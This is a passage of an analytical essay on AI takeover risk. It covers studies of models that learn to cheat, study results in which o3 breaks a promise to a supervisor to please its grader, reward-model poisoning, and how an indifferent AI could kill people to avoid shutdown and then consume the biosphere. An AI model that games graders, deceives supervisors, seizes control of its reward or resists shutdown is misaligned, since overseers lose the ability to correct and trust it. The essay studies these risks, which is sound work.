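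The researchers also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, with about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The resulting models described cheating favorably, but those descriptions were a poor guide to their behavior. After they learned to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models without this preparation.

Other researchers got different results. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on real programming tasks made a model more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not make it broadly malicious. Another team found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable. The trading assistant was also not necessarily hostile when it framed a colleague, since it stood to gain influence by doing so.

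### Siding with the grader

A model might also cheat simply to get a high score, giving little weight to anything else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They examined whether models tried to satisfy people or the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work during training. It is usually impossible to tell, because the grader rewards what people want.

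The researchers separated the two by changing what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and choose between keeping that promise and completing a programming task.

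They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

More training made the model more dishonest when it thought the grader wanted results, and more honest when it thought the grader wanted honesty. This looks much more like disregard than malice, because a model that wished the supervisor harm would have had no reason to become more honest in the second case.

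The same change appeared in harmless matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, later versions more often followed the grader's preference when it conflicted with the wishes of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with an imaginary European law. Their choices between users and leaders changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat had a similar effect. Before the training, the grader's preference shifted the model's choice between two ways of writing code by an average of 33 percentage points across three such conflicts. Afterwards, it shifted the choice by an average of 86 points.

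The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. Breaking a promise about a tool is also very different from disregarding somebody's life. But a far more powerful AI that cared only about its grader's approval could still be dangerous. Nobody could lower its score if it controlled the grader, so it would have a reason to take control and to stop people from taking it back.

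### What tests can show about a stronger system

Gupta and colleagues argue that many studies of emergent misalignment need stronger evidence for their conclusions. Many use only about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers in different ways, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model acted as judge and where they set the threshold. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. Part of the effect may therefore come from unusual training of any kind.

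They also warn that a model that seems to intend harm may be playing a part or following cues in the prompt. The distinction matters less if the model can act on the world, because a model playing a villain could still delete real files or send real threats. But it matters a great deal for predicting a stronger system's goals, since a role, unlike a goal, may disappear when the prompt changes.

Macé and colleagues describe two possibilities. A tendency that a model picks up early might harden into a lasting goal, so a spiteful one could survive all later training. Or the final goal might depend mainly on how the model is built and what training rewards in the end, so early habits would matter little. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for a superintelligence. The results from o3 suggest that long training by reward can make a grader's approval more important to a model, but they do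 not show that it erases the characters learned from human writing.

The experiments also did not test whether models would give something up purely to make someone worse off, which would be the clearest test of hostility. Researchers could adapt the farming game used to measure care for animals by putting an animal far from the tractor's route and seeing whether a model spends fuel to run it over.

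### Whether exact indifference is likely

A system trained on human writing seems unlikely to give people's welfare a weight of exactly zero. It has learned in great detail what helps and hurts people, and training adjusts billions of numbers without anyone setting them so that welfare counts for nothing. Nearly all the characters it has learned to imitate care what happens to people, whether they want to help or harm them. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, training moved models from a helpful character towards a villainous one rather than an indifferent one.

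However, a weight of zero need not be a coincidence, as the paperclip maximiser shows. Long training by reward might also give a system a goal that leaves people out, even if the system began by imitating human writing. Wanting the grader's approval could be one such goal. The argument against exact indifference is therefore stronger for a system that learned mostly from text than for one that training by reward has changed a great deal.

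A very small weight on human welfare might make no difference during a takeover, but it could decide what happened to people afterwards. Whether the weight was positive or negative would then be crucial. An AI that cared very slightly might save everyone, but one that was very slightly hostile could hurt them just as easily, and might keep them alive to do so.

Developers try to train models to treat people well, and hardly anyone tries to do the opposite, so an AI seems more likely to give human welfare a small positive weight than a small negative one. Research on emergent misalignment is a reason not to be too confident of this, because training on programming tasks led some models to talk of enslaving people.

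## What machine disregard would do to the rest of life on Earth

People are the only species to have reshaped the whole planet while paying little attention to most of what lives on it. Their record gives some idea of what an indifferent machine economy might do to forests, reefs and animals. It also shows what happens to wildlife when people leave an area, which would matter if machines removed people first.

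### How people drive other species extinct

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, the main catalogue of species at risk. The December 2026 edition covers 180,090 species and lists 50,633 of them, or 28%, as threatened with extinction, according to Hooray News' *Sei Whales Got a Promotion, Though Not to Corner Office Status* (2026). IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025) gave a lower number, 48,646, but the same percentage, so almost all of the increase came from biologists assessing more species. The 28% figure does not apply to life as a whole, because biologists have assessed nearly all birds and mammals but very few insects or fungi.

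IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on nature, estimated in 2019 that about a million species faced extinction. The Ecologist's *A million species threatened* lists the assessment's five main causes: changes in land and sea use, direct exploitation of living things, climate change, pollution and invasive species. Farming accounts for a large part of the changes in land and sea use.

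For the same assessment, Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, screened 45,162 studies and kept 163 that compared at least two of the five causes. This stopped a cause from ranking highly just because scientists had studied it more. Land and sea use ranked first, exploitation second and pollution third. The difference between the first two was statistically significant on land but not overall. At sea, exploitation ranked first and climate change second. Nearly 30% of the individual comparisons went against the overall order.

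None of the five causes is a wish to wipe out other species. A farmer who ploughs a meadow takes the land that its butterflies live on, and a trawler takes the fish themselves. Other harm happens as a side effect, sometimes thousands of kilometres away. Changes in Antarctic sea ice will halve the number of emperor penguins by the 2080s, according to projections in IUCN's *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026). People who burn coal contribute to this loss without intending to harm penguins. Cities and farms also take water from rivers, and water extraction and drought are pushing freshwater molluscs towards extinction, as Nitnaware reports in *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*.

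People have sometimes killed animals to get rid of them. Between 1888 and 1909, the government of Tasmania paid 2,184 bounties for dead thylacines, striped marsupial predators that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The species later died out. The farmers wanted to protect their sheep, and would have had no reason to pay for killing thylacines on an island without sheep.

Machines could do more harm to other species than people have, or less. People give other species some weight, and pay for nature reserves and zoos, so a machine that gave other species none might do more damage with the same power. But people also need fertile soil, fresh water and mild weather, which is why they have taken over so many of the places where wildlife does best. Machines don't need food, so a machine economy would have little reason to farm or trawl the sea, which cause much of the harm that people do now.

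### What happens where people leave

Some animals recover when people merely stop killing them. Whalers caught hundreds of thousands of sei whales in the twentieth century and mostly stopped in the 1970s. The number of mature whales has since risen from about 15,000 to about 45,000, according to IUCN estimates in Nitnaware's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. That may still be 50–70% below the 1956 level.

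The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, could not have recovered just by being left alone, because hunters had killed every wild one by the 1970s. More than 1,200 mature animals now live in the wild because people bred oryx in captivity and released them. The Iberian lynx and the kākāpō, a flightless parrot, also needed special programmes. A study described by the University of Cambridge found six times more species declining than improving. An indifferent machine would run no conservation programmes, so species that now depend on human help might die out even if it left them alone.

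The best-known case of wildlife returning to abandoned land is around the Chernobyl nuclear power station. After a reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet authorities moved about 116,000 people away. The parts of Ukraine and Belarus that remain closed cover about 4,700 square kilometres. In 2015 Tatiana Deryabina and colleagues published counts from the Belarusian side, based on helicopter surveys and tracks in snow. Elk, deer and wild boar were about as common there as in four uncontaminated nature reserves in the region, and wolves were more than seven times as common. The researchers found no sign of fewer mammals where radiation was higher.

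Anders Møller and Timothy Mousseau dispute that last finding. They also counted tracks in snow, on the Ukrainian side, and found fewer mammals in more radioactive places, where they had earlier reported fewer insects and spiders. Both teams could be partly right, since radiation may harm individual animals while the end of hunting and farming helps the population more. Few good counts exist from before the accident, so it is hard to say how much wildlife the area has gained.

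The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea, about 250 kilometres long and 4 wide, has had almost no civilian residents since 1953. In 2018 South Korea's National Institute of Ecology reported 5,929 species in and around it, including 101 of the country's 267 endangered species. This count does not show how many animals there are or whether their numbers have grown. Landmines keep biologists out of much of the zone, so many of the records come from the restricted strip just south of it, where people still farm. Soldiers also burn vegetation to keep a clear view. The zone's red-crowned cranes feed in winter on grain left in nearby rice fields, so a complete human withdrawal might harm them.

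Farm animals would lose much more than wild mammals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the world's livestock contain about 14 times as much carbon as its wild mammals. Without people or machines to feed them, most chickens and pigs in closed sheds would die within days, though some cattle and goats would probably go feral.

### How much land a machine economy would need

If machines replaced people, the end of farming would increase the area of wild land, and whatever the machines built would reduce it. A rough calculation, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, shows which effect would be larger. It assumes that the machines get all their energy from solar farms on land.

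Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres, almost a third of the world's land. A typical solar farm, with gaps between its rows of panels, produces something like 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day, night and the seasons. Good panels packed edge to edge might produce 40, because the ground receives about 190 watts per square metre on average and the panels turn about a fifth of that into electricity. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so solar farms on all of today's farmland could supply between

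(4.8 × 10¹³ × 10) ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 24

and 96 times present energy use.

| Energy use compared with today's | Land needed at 10 watts per square metre (million km²) | Land needed at 40 watts per square metre (million km²) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 20 | 5 |
| 24 times | 48 | 12 |
| 50 times | 100 | 25 |
| 96 times | 192 | 48 |

A machine economy ten times the size of the human one could leave more than half of today's farmland to go wild. At some point between 24 and 96 times the size, it would start to need more land than farming does now, and wild nature would lose land.

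These inputs are fairly generous to people, because engines and power stations waste much of the energy people use now as heat. The same amount of solar electricity would do considerably more work. The assumption that the machines would build on farmland is less certain. An indifferent AI would choose sites for sunshine and ease of building, and probably start in deserts. The Sahara alone could supply more than four times present energy use, even at the lower figure. Desert animals would lose their habitat, while forests grew back over abandoned fields elsewhere.

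Growth makes the outlook worse. An economy that started at today's energy use and doubled it every year would fill an area equal to all farmland in about five to seven years, and the rest of the ice-free land about 18 months later. At 2% annual growth, filling the farmland-sized area would take 160 to 230 years. Tropical forest needs more than a century to regain its full mass and mix of species after farmers abandon a field, so it would have time to recover only if the machine economy grew slowly or stopped growing.

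Other kinds of power would change the result. Nuclear reactors take up little land, but their waste heat would threaten most complex life after about nine doublings. Solar farms on land would leave the oceans mostly alone, and fish might do very well for a time, since fishing is the main cause of decline at sea. They would do worse if machines mined the seabed or used seawater for cooling on a vast scale.

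### Why efficiency might not help

A very advanced AI could make far more from each square metre than people can, which might seem to leave more room for nature. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo explains why it might not. In a thought experiment, Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines superintelligent machines running companies in a free market with few laws to restrain them. The companies that keep the most money to reinvest grow fastest and crowd out the others. In simplified form,

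money to reinvest = production − wages − payments to investors − wear on equipment − taxes

This calculation leaves out wildlife and counts environmental damage only if it lowers production. A company that learns to make the same goods on half the land would use all of the land to make twice as much, rather than leave half of it wild. Economists call this a rebound effect, and Pueyo expects it to be extreme when technology is extremely good and growth has no legal limit.

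Pueyo also suggests that advanced technology could produce substitutes for any natural product people now buy. That would help some species, since nobody would need to catch fish if factories could make a substitute. But it would also remove the financial incentive to preserve forests as a source of timber.

The thought experiment assumes near-perfect technology and very weak government, so it doesn't predict what real markets will do. But it suggests that the biosphere could suffer even if no single AI sought unlimited resources, because competition could favor companies that grow even if most were content to stay small. A law reserving land for wildlife would change the outcome only while someone could enforce it.

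### Whether nature would outlast humanity

Some writers on AI risk think that if an AI killed everyone, the rest of life on Earth would die soon afterwards, as machines mined the planet and surrounded the Sun with collectors. Many people picture trees growing through empty cities after human extinction, as they have at Chernobyl. That could happen after a nuclear war or a pandemic, which would leave nothing behind to compete with plants for sunlight and land. After a takeover, the AI would still be there, and its industry could use the same light, water and minerals much more effectively than living things do.

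In an online debate, one participant put the chance that nature would survive an AI takeover that killed every human at under 0.1%. A critic guessed about 1%, partly because the critic's own reasoning might be wrong, but put the chance at tens of per cent if the takeover left a small number of people alive. An AI with some reason to keep a few people alive would probably keep part of the Earth habitable, and the survivors could protect some wildlife even with a tiny share of the AI's resources.

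There are good reasons to expect humans and the rest of life on Earth to share the same fate. If an AI cared enough about living things to preserve forests, it would probably care enough to spare people, and if it wanted the Earth's surface for industry, it would have to clear the forests as well. But other life could survive even if people did not. A fairly weak AI might kill everyone because people, unlike other species, could stop it, and then leave wild places intact because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. An AI might also learn to value conservation, which is a common value in human writing and may be simpler to learn than everything people want for themselves.

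An AI might also have no use for rapid growth. If it only wanted to make sure nobody could switch it off, killing people with a disease might be enough, and the forests could then spread much as they have at Chernobyl. Nature would survive less than once in a thousand such takeovers only if almost every AI willing to kill everyone also wanted most of the planet. The argument that more resources are always useful makes this plausible for many AIs, but it doesn't justify that much confidence about all of them.

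The odds also depend on what counts as nature. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes began to transform the atmosphere by releasing oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life of the time. Some of the older kinds of microbe survived in mud and other places without oxygen, and they still live there and in animals' guts. Living things might likewise survive in places that machines had no reason to use.

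Microbes would be especially hard to get rid of. Some live kilometres underground, and at least one kind can grow at 122 °C. They could survive warming that killed every tree and mammal, but not if the AI took the planet apart. Doing that might be less useful than it sounds, because most of the Earth is iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, and machines might run short of rarer elements long before they had used the rest. Pueyo points out, though, that an economy with enough energy could recover scarce minerals it had scattered. So some form of life is much more likely to outlast humanity than forests and whales are.

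### Lovelock's cool planet

The British scientist James Lovelock, best known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things together help to keep the Earth fit for life, was more hopeful. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, written with Bryan Appleyard, he predicted that electronic beings would soon think thousands of times faster than people and take over as the planet's leading form of life. He argued that these machines would have a reason to protect other living things, because they would need a cool Earth and living things help to keep it cool.

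Lovelock knew that electronics can work at temperatures that would kill an animal. But he thought an ocean planet much hotter than about 50 °C would become too corrosive for machines as well, so both electronic and organic life would have reason to keep the planet from overheating.

Heat is bad for machines. The minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information is proportional to the computer's absolute temperature. If the Earth warmed by 12 °C, from 288 to 300 kelvins, that minimum would rise by about 4%, and ordinary solar panels would lose around 5% of their output. A machine economy would have reason to avoid such losses.

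A machine economy that could grow tenfold by heating the planet until most mammals could not survive over large areas would gain far more than it lost. Lovelock's limit of 50 °C is 35 °C above the present average temperature, and most familiar animals and plants would be gone before the Earth reached it.

His argument also depends on living things being a good way to cool the planet. Over very long periods they may be. Plants and microbes help break down rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, and in 1989 David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk estimated that the Earth might be 15 to 45 °C warmer without this help. But the process takes hundreds of thousands of years to have its full effect, and an AI could fill the Earth with factories in a few decades.

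Over decades, the most obvious cost of destroying the biosphere would be the carbon it released. Burning all 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things would add about 260 parts per million of carbon dioxide to an atmosphere that now contains about 430. If each doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 3 °C, the extra warming would be

3 × log₂(690 ÷ 430) ≈ 2 °C

The oceans would absorb some of the gas, and rotting soils would add more. To cancel the warming, an AI could put up sunshades or make the ground more reflective. It could also move its most heat-sensitive work to Antarctica or into space.

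Lovelock's machines would therefore protect life only because it was useful to them, and only until something else did the job better. They would also have no reason to protect all of it, since algae and fast-growing trees could take up carbon without tigers or orchids. Living things even do machines some harm, because plants made the oxygen that rusts them.

### What AI does to the environment now

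So far, AI has had a small effect on the biosphere compared with farming or fishing. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that do not run AI, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. That was about 1.5% of the world's electricity and about a quarter of 1% of all the energy people used. Data centres use more now, and AI is a large part of the growth.

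Solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre would need about 4,700 square kilometres to generate that electricity, roughly the size of the closed area around Chernobyl. Farmland covers ten thousand times as much land. Most data centres do not run on solar power, and the agency estimated that generating their electricity released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 0.5% of emissions from burning fuel.

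It also estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including the water used to produce their electricity. Farms withdraw about 5,000 times as much, although some of that flows back into rivers. But a data centre that takes water from a small river in a dry year could seriously harm a mussel species that lives nowhere else, and about 44% of freshwater mollusc species are already threatened. Mining metals for computer hardware can also destroy habitats.

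AI also helps conservationists. In 2018 Mohammad Sadegh Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained a system on 3.2 million photographs from automatic cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti. It could identify the animals in 99.3% of the images as accurately as teams of human volunteers, and so save more than 17,000 hours of work. In 2024 Global Fishing Watch used AI to search satellite images for ships and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Fishing is the main threat to life at sea, so finding these vessels may help wildlife more than making a data centre more efficient.

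But better information doesn't protect anything unless a government acts on it, by stopping the boats or fencing off the forest. The same methods can also make logging, fishing and intensive farming cheaper. According to The Wildlife Society, habitat loss from farming, logging and deforestation is the main reason birds are declining. Over the next few years, AI's effect on these industries could therefore matter more to other species than its own use of land and water.

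### Goals that cover the whole biosphere

Most proposals for making AI safe concern what people want. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposed building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Such a machine would protect beetles if enough people cared about them, but it would give no weight to the beetles' own interests.

Some researchers want AI to take account of animals that can feel. In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024) thinks this is too narrow because it leaves out the plants, fungi and natural cycles those animals depend on. Korecki proposes a broader minimum rule, that AI should not harm the biosphere.

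One of his arguments starts from human interests. AI should not harm humans, harming the biosphere harms humans, and so AI should not harm the biosphere. This appeals to people who care only about humanity. But the second step is not always true. Wiping out the mosquitoes that spread malaria might damage part of the biosphere and still do people much more good than harm. The argument would also be much weaker if people could live in sealed cities and make their food in factories.

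Korecki also argues that harming the biosphere may be wrong in itself, perhaps because it has rights. He admits that this view could make an AI dangerous to people, who do more damage to other species than any other living thing does. He replies that humans are part of the biosphere, so harming them would harm it.

Korecki's own definition of harm weakens that reply. He suggests measuring harm by the fall in the number of living beings that the Earth's natural systems can support. By that measure, removing people and letting their farms grow wild could count as an improvement. And since nearly all living beings are microbes, an AI that tried to keep the total high might do it with ponds of bacteria. A safer rule would need to protect people separately and value different kinds of life by something other than their numbers.

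Korecki would rather give AI a rule against harming the biosphere than the goal of making it flourish, because people know much more about what damages nature than about what would be best for it. He also warns against asking AI to optimise nature, since raising the numbers of one species can harm another and nobody understands ecosystems well enough to list everything that matters. He prefers using AI to study living systems while disturbing them as little as possible, for instance by helping researchers decode sperm whale calls. He suggests that language models could also represent animals and ecosystems in court, although a model trained on human writing would still give a human version of their interests.

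Korecki's most unusual suggestion is to build an AI that depends on the biosphere. Its body would work only while certain natural cycles continued, and would rot away at the end of its life. He expects that such a machine would have no incentive to destroy living things and would want to protect them.

People depend completely on the biosphere and have still damaged a great deal of it, which suggests that an AI's dependence on the biosphere would not guarantee its protection. Each farmer or fishing crew gains from taking a little more, while the loss falls mostly on others or comes later. A single AI that planned far ahead would avoid some of that problem. But it would also have a reason to redesign itself so that it no longer needed the biosphere, and in the meantime it could get rid of any species it did not depend on.

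## Why it is hard to predict whether the outcome is good or bad

Even someone who knew an AI was about to take over might not know whether the result would be better or worse than the alternative. A tiny difference in the AI's preferences could decide whether people live, and an AI that cares about people in the wrong way could be worse for them than one that doesn't care at all. People also judge outcomes by different standards, some of which give nearly opposite rankings of the same four scenarios.

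### The jump near zero

Suppose keeping humanity alive takes a billionth of an AI's resources, and the AI values human survival at some fraction of everything else it hopes to achieve. It spares people if that fraction is more than a billionth. A drop from 1.1 billionths to 0.9 billionths would therefore change the outcome from everyone living to everyone dying.

Most preferences do not work like this. A city council that cares slightly less about parks builds slightly fewer of them. But an AI close to the threshold finds the two options almost equally good, so a trivial change can tip the decision, while for people the options could hardly be further apart. (The change would be more gradual if the AI valued each additional person less than the one before, because it might then keep some people and not others.)

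No existing test could measure a weight that small. In the farming game that tested care for animals, most detours used far too much fuel to reveal it, and even the free ones cannot settle the matter if agents are sometimes careless. Suppose an agent chooses the better of two options with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/0.01))

where d is the difference in value between them, as a fraction of a full tank. It then makes the better choice about 73% of the time when the difference is 1%. When the difference is a billionth, it makes the better choice 50.0000025% of the time, and researchers would need at least 400 trillion trials to tell that from a coin toss. The weight might also change later, as developers trained the model further or as it reflected on its goals.

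A forecast can change gradually even where the outcome changes abruptly. Suppose someone knows only that w lies between 10⁻¹⁵ and 1, and thinks each power of ten equally likely. The chance that w is above a billionth is then 9 in 15, or 60%. If keeping people alive takes a hundred times less, so that w need only be above 10⁻¹¹, the chance rises to 73%. Large errors about the resources involved therefore change the forecast only moderately. The forecast depends much more on the range that the forecaster started with, including the chance that w is zero or negative, and no experiment has supplied that range.

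### Near misses

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, argues in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that more care from an AI would not always be better, even if no care is bad and perfect care is good. He calls an AI a "near miss" if its goals are almost, but not quite, what people wanted. A paperclip maximiser would fill space with paperclips, which cannot suffer. An AI that had nearly learned human values might fill space with minds, because people value them, but get something wrong that makes them suffer.

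His most extreme example is an AI with a perfect formula for everything people value, except that a stray minus sign makes it minimise the total instead of maximising it, so a more accurate formula would make the result worse. In a milder example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but a small mistake about what happiness is leads it to create minds with severe depression or anxiety. Because this AI would not be aiming at suffering, it would cause much less of it in each part of space than the first AI, but the total could still be enormous.

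The minus sign turns a caring machine into a hostile one by changing a large positive w in U = G + wH into an equally large negative one. The same kind of error in a paperclip maximiser would leave w at zero and produce a machine that destroys paperclips.

People make similar mistakes with each other. In 2016 an IT staffer on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign looked at a suspicious email sent to the campaign's chairman, John Podesta. He meant to call the email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Tomasik points out that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

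*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an accident at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model was rewarded for text that people would rate badly. This alone would usually have produced nonsense. But the bug also flipped the sign of a second term, which normally kept the model's writing close to ordinary language, and the model learned to write fluent English that would be rated badly. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent opening to continue. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

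The accident shows that Tomasik's first example is not purely imaginary. The model learned to write the kind of text that raters had scored lowest. But the result was "maximally bad" only by those ratings, and people can think of far worse things than explicit text. The mistake was also obvious to anyone who read a few lines. The researchers suggested letting any rater stop a training run that had gone wrong, as workers on Toyota's assembly lines can stop the line by pulling a cord. That would catch a reversed sign but might miss a subtle error about happiness.

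Bad data can have a similar effect without any bug. Developers often train a separate reward model to stand in for human raters and score a language model's answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes training a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from one subject, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. The reward model then scored harmful answers higher in seven other subjects. The reversal was more complete than when the researchers trained the underlying language model on the same data. They chose the bad data on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen by accident.

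Tomasik describes how the risk of a near miss might depend on the amount of research on making AI share human values. With no research, a near miss is almost impossible because the AI's goals have nothing to do with people. The risk rises with more research, peaks, and then falls to zero if the research is perfect. Whether a little more research raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on whether we have passed the peak. He would prefer more work on designs in which no small error could produce an AI that aims to cause suffering.

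He also gives a calculation for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will contain a millionth as much suffering as it could. An AI with the goal of preventing suffering can then remove at most that millionth, but if its goal gets reversed, it could create the maximum. On these figures, giving an AI this goal does more expected harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. The calculation favors giving an AI the goal of creating more of something rare, such as happiness or paperclips, because a reversal could remove only the small amount that would otherwise exist.

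Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no firm opinion on whether near misses are worse overall. A paperclip maximiser might simulate creatures in agony because the simulations were useful for some computation, and it would have no reason not to. An AI that had learned most human values might at least refuse to allow torture. Some near misses would also produce fewer minds than people would have created, and so perhaps less suffering.

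Other writers think outcomes of this kind deserve as much attention as extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that suffering on a vast scale is about as serious and as likely as extinction. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* adds that, even without a mistake, an AI that faithfully followed present human values might make human failings permanent, such as how people treat farmed animals.

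### Four scenarios and three standards

Whether an outcome is good or bad also depends on what one counts. The table compares four possible results of an AI takeover on three measures: human survival, the variety of species, and the total welfare of individual animals.

The numbers for animal welfare are invented to show how the comparison works. In this example, the total welfare of wild animals today is +100 if their lives are good on balance and −100 if they are bad, and the total for farm animals is −10. The example also includes the assumption that there would be 5% more wild animals without people.

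| Scenario | People alive | Variety of species | Animal welfare if wild lives are good | Animal welfare if wild lives are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything destroyed | None | Microbes at most | 0 | 0 |
| People gone, nature left | None | Nearly all present species, some recovering | +105 | −105 |
| A few people kept in shelters, nature cleared | A few | Very little | 0 | 0 |
| People and nature both preserved as they are | Eight billion | Most present species, many declining | +90 | −110 |

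Someone who cares only about human survival would rank the last scenario best and see no difference between the top two. Someone who cares only about the variety of species would prefer nature without people. Judged by animal welfare, the destruction of everything is a disaster if wild animals' lives are good, but ties for the best outcome if they are bad. *Human extinction’s impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a draft on an effective altruism forum, likewise says that if an AI controlled the Earth and left no animals on it, there would be neither good nor bad animal welfare for as long as the AI stayed in control.

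Small changes to the invented numbers also matter. If farm animals counted as −2 instead of −10, the last column's total for preserving both would be −102, no longer worse than the total for nature without people.

Few people use only one of these standards, and most would think that the deaths of eight billion people outweigh nearly anything in the other columns. But anyone who gives animals some weight has to decide how much, and there are so many wild animals that even a small weight could matter. The forum post mentions high estimates of about 10¹⁸ animals that can feel, or more than 100 million for each person. These estimates leave out many mites and tiny worms.

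The comparison also depends on how people would treat animals if they survived, which the table assumes would be the same as now. Human survival would look much better for animals if people later gave up factory farming and learned to help wild animals, but it could look much worse if they took wildlife to other planets without improving its life. Even without people, animals might not all stay wild, because the Earth could stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years and another species might eventually invent farming.

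### Whether wild animals have good lives

Most wild animals die before adulthood, though many people picture them as healthy adults. In a population that stays the same size, each pair of parents has on average two offspring that survive to replace them. If a pair of frogs produces 2,000 eggs, about 1,998 of the offspring die young, many of them from hunger or predation.

Suppose each of the two survivors lives for five years, and a day of a frog's life is mildly pleasant on average. Together they have 3,650 pleasant days. If each early death is as bad as two of these days are good, the 1,998 early deaths cancel out 3,996 pleasant days, and the family's total is below zero. If each is only as bad as one such day is good, the total is well above zero. If nine-tenths of the young die before they can feel anything, each of the other early deaths would have to be as bad as about 18 pleasant days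 are good to cancel out the survivors' lives.

Nobody can measure how much wild animals suffer or enjoy their lives. Biologists can count a frog's eggs, but they do not know when a tadpole begins to feel, whether an ordinary day is pleasant for a frog or how bad it is to be eaten. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019, Ng and Zach Groff found a mistake in the mathematics behind that argument and concluded that either could be greater.

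People who think wild lives are mostly bad point to how many animals die young. People who think they are mostly good reply that dying often takes minutes, while feeding, resting and basking in the sun fill most of an animal's time. They add that an animal that always feels bad cannot use pain to tell when something has gone wrong. This is a reason to expect feelings to vary, but they could vary and still be bad on average.

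The answer also depends on which animals can feel. If only vertebrates and a few others such as octopuses can, farming and fishing may cause a large part of all animal suffering, and the forum post suggests that human extinction might then reduce that suffering. If mites and other very small creatures can suffer too, there are so many of them that their suffering could outweigh all the harm people do to farm animals. Nobody has good estimates of whether human activity increases or decreases their numbers.

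A machine economy that killed most wildlife could therefore be a catastrophe or a relief by the welfare standard, depending on facts about animal minds that nobody knows. The chance that it would be a relief is not a good reason to want it to happen. The standard leaves out the people who would die and the value of species, and a guess about what animals feel is a poor basis for anything irreversible. According to the post, writers who focus on suffering have also argued against raising the risk of human extinction, even assuming that extinction would reduce suffering.

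### Losing at chess

Yudkowsky's main reply to such doubts is that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the steps towards them are not. An amateur playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can be almost certain of losing but cannot predict its next move, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. Similarly, he argues, people could be sure that a superintelligence would defeat them without knowing how.

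An AI could be dangerous even if we cannot describe its plan. Uncertainty about the plan also does not make every outcome equally likely. When an amateur plays chess against a much stronger player, the moves are hard to foresee, but nobody gives the amateur a 50% chance of winning.

An amateur can predict losing to the chess program Stockfish because they know that it is much stronger and that it is trying to win. Suppose someone has secretly changed the program, so that it may be trying to win, to draw or to get checkmated as fast as possible. The amateur can still be confident that Stockfish will achieve its goal, but can no longer predict who will win. Similarly, a superintelligence's strength supports the forecast that people could not stop it, but whether they would survive depends on its goals, which the chess analogy does not help predict.

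Chess is also a game in which one player's win is the other's loss, so the analogy holds if the AI's goals conflict with human survival that directly. They would if the AI wanted all of the Earth's resources and gave people no weight. If it had even a slight reason to spare people, the AI and people could both get most of what they wanted.

Yudkowsky and others also argue that very few of the possible ways to arrange the matter on Earth include living people, so an AI that reshapes the planet for almost any other purpose will leave none alive. Large random changes to finely tuned living things are usually harmful for the same reason. The argument works for an AI that remakes everything without regard to people. But people already exist, so an AI with a small reason to keep them would only have to leave the current arrangement alone, rather than find such a rare one by chance.

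### What researchers and forecasters expect

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

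Many of the researchers surveyed saw a real chance that the outcome would be the opposite of what they expected. About 68% thought good outcomes from very capable AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

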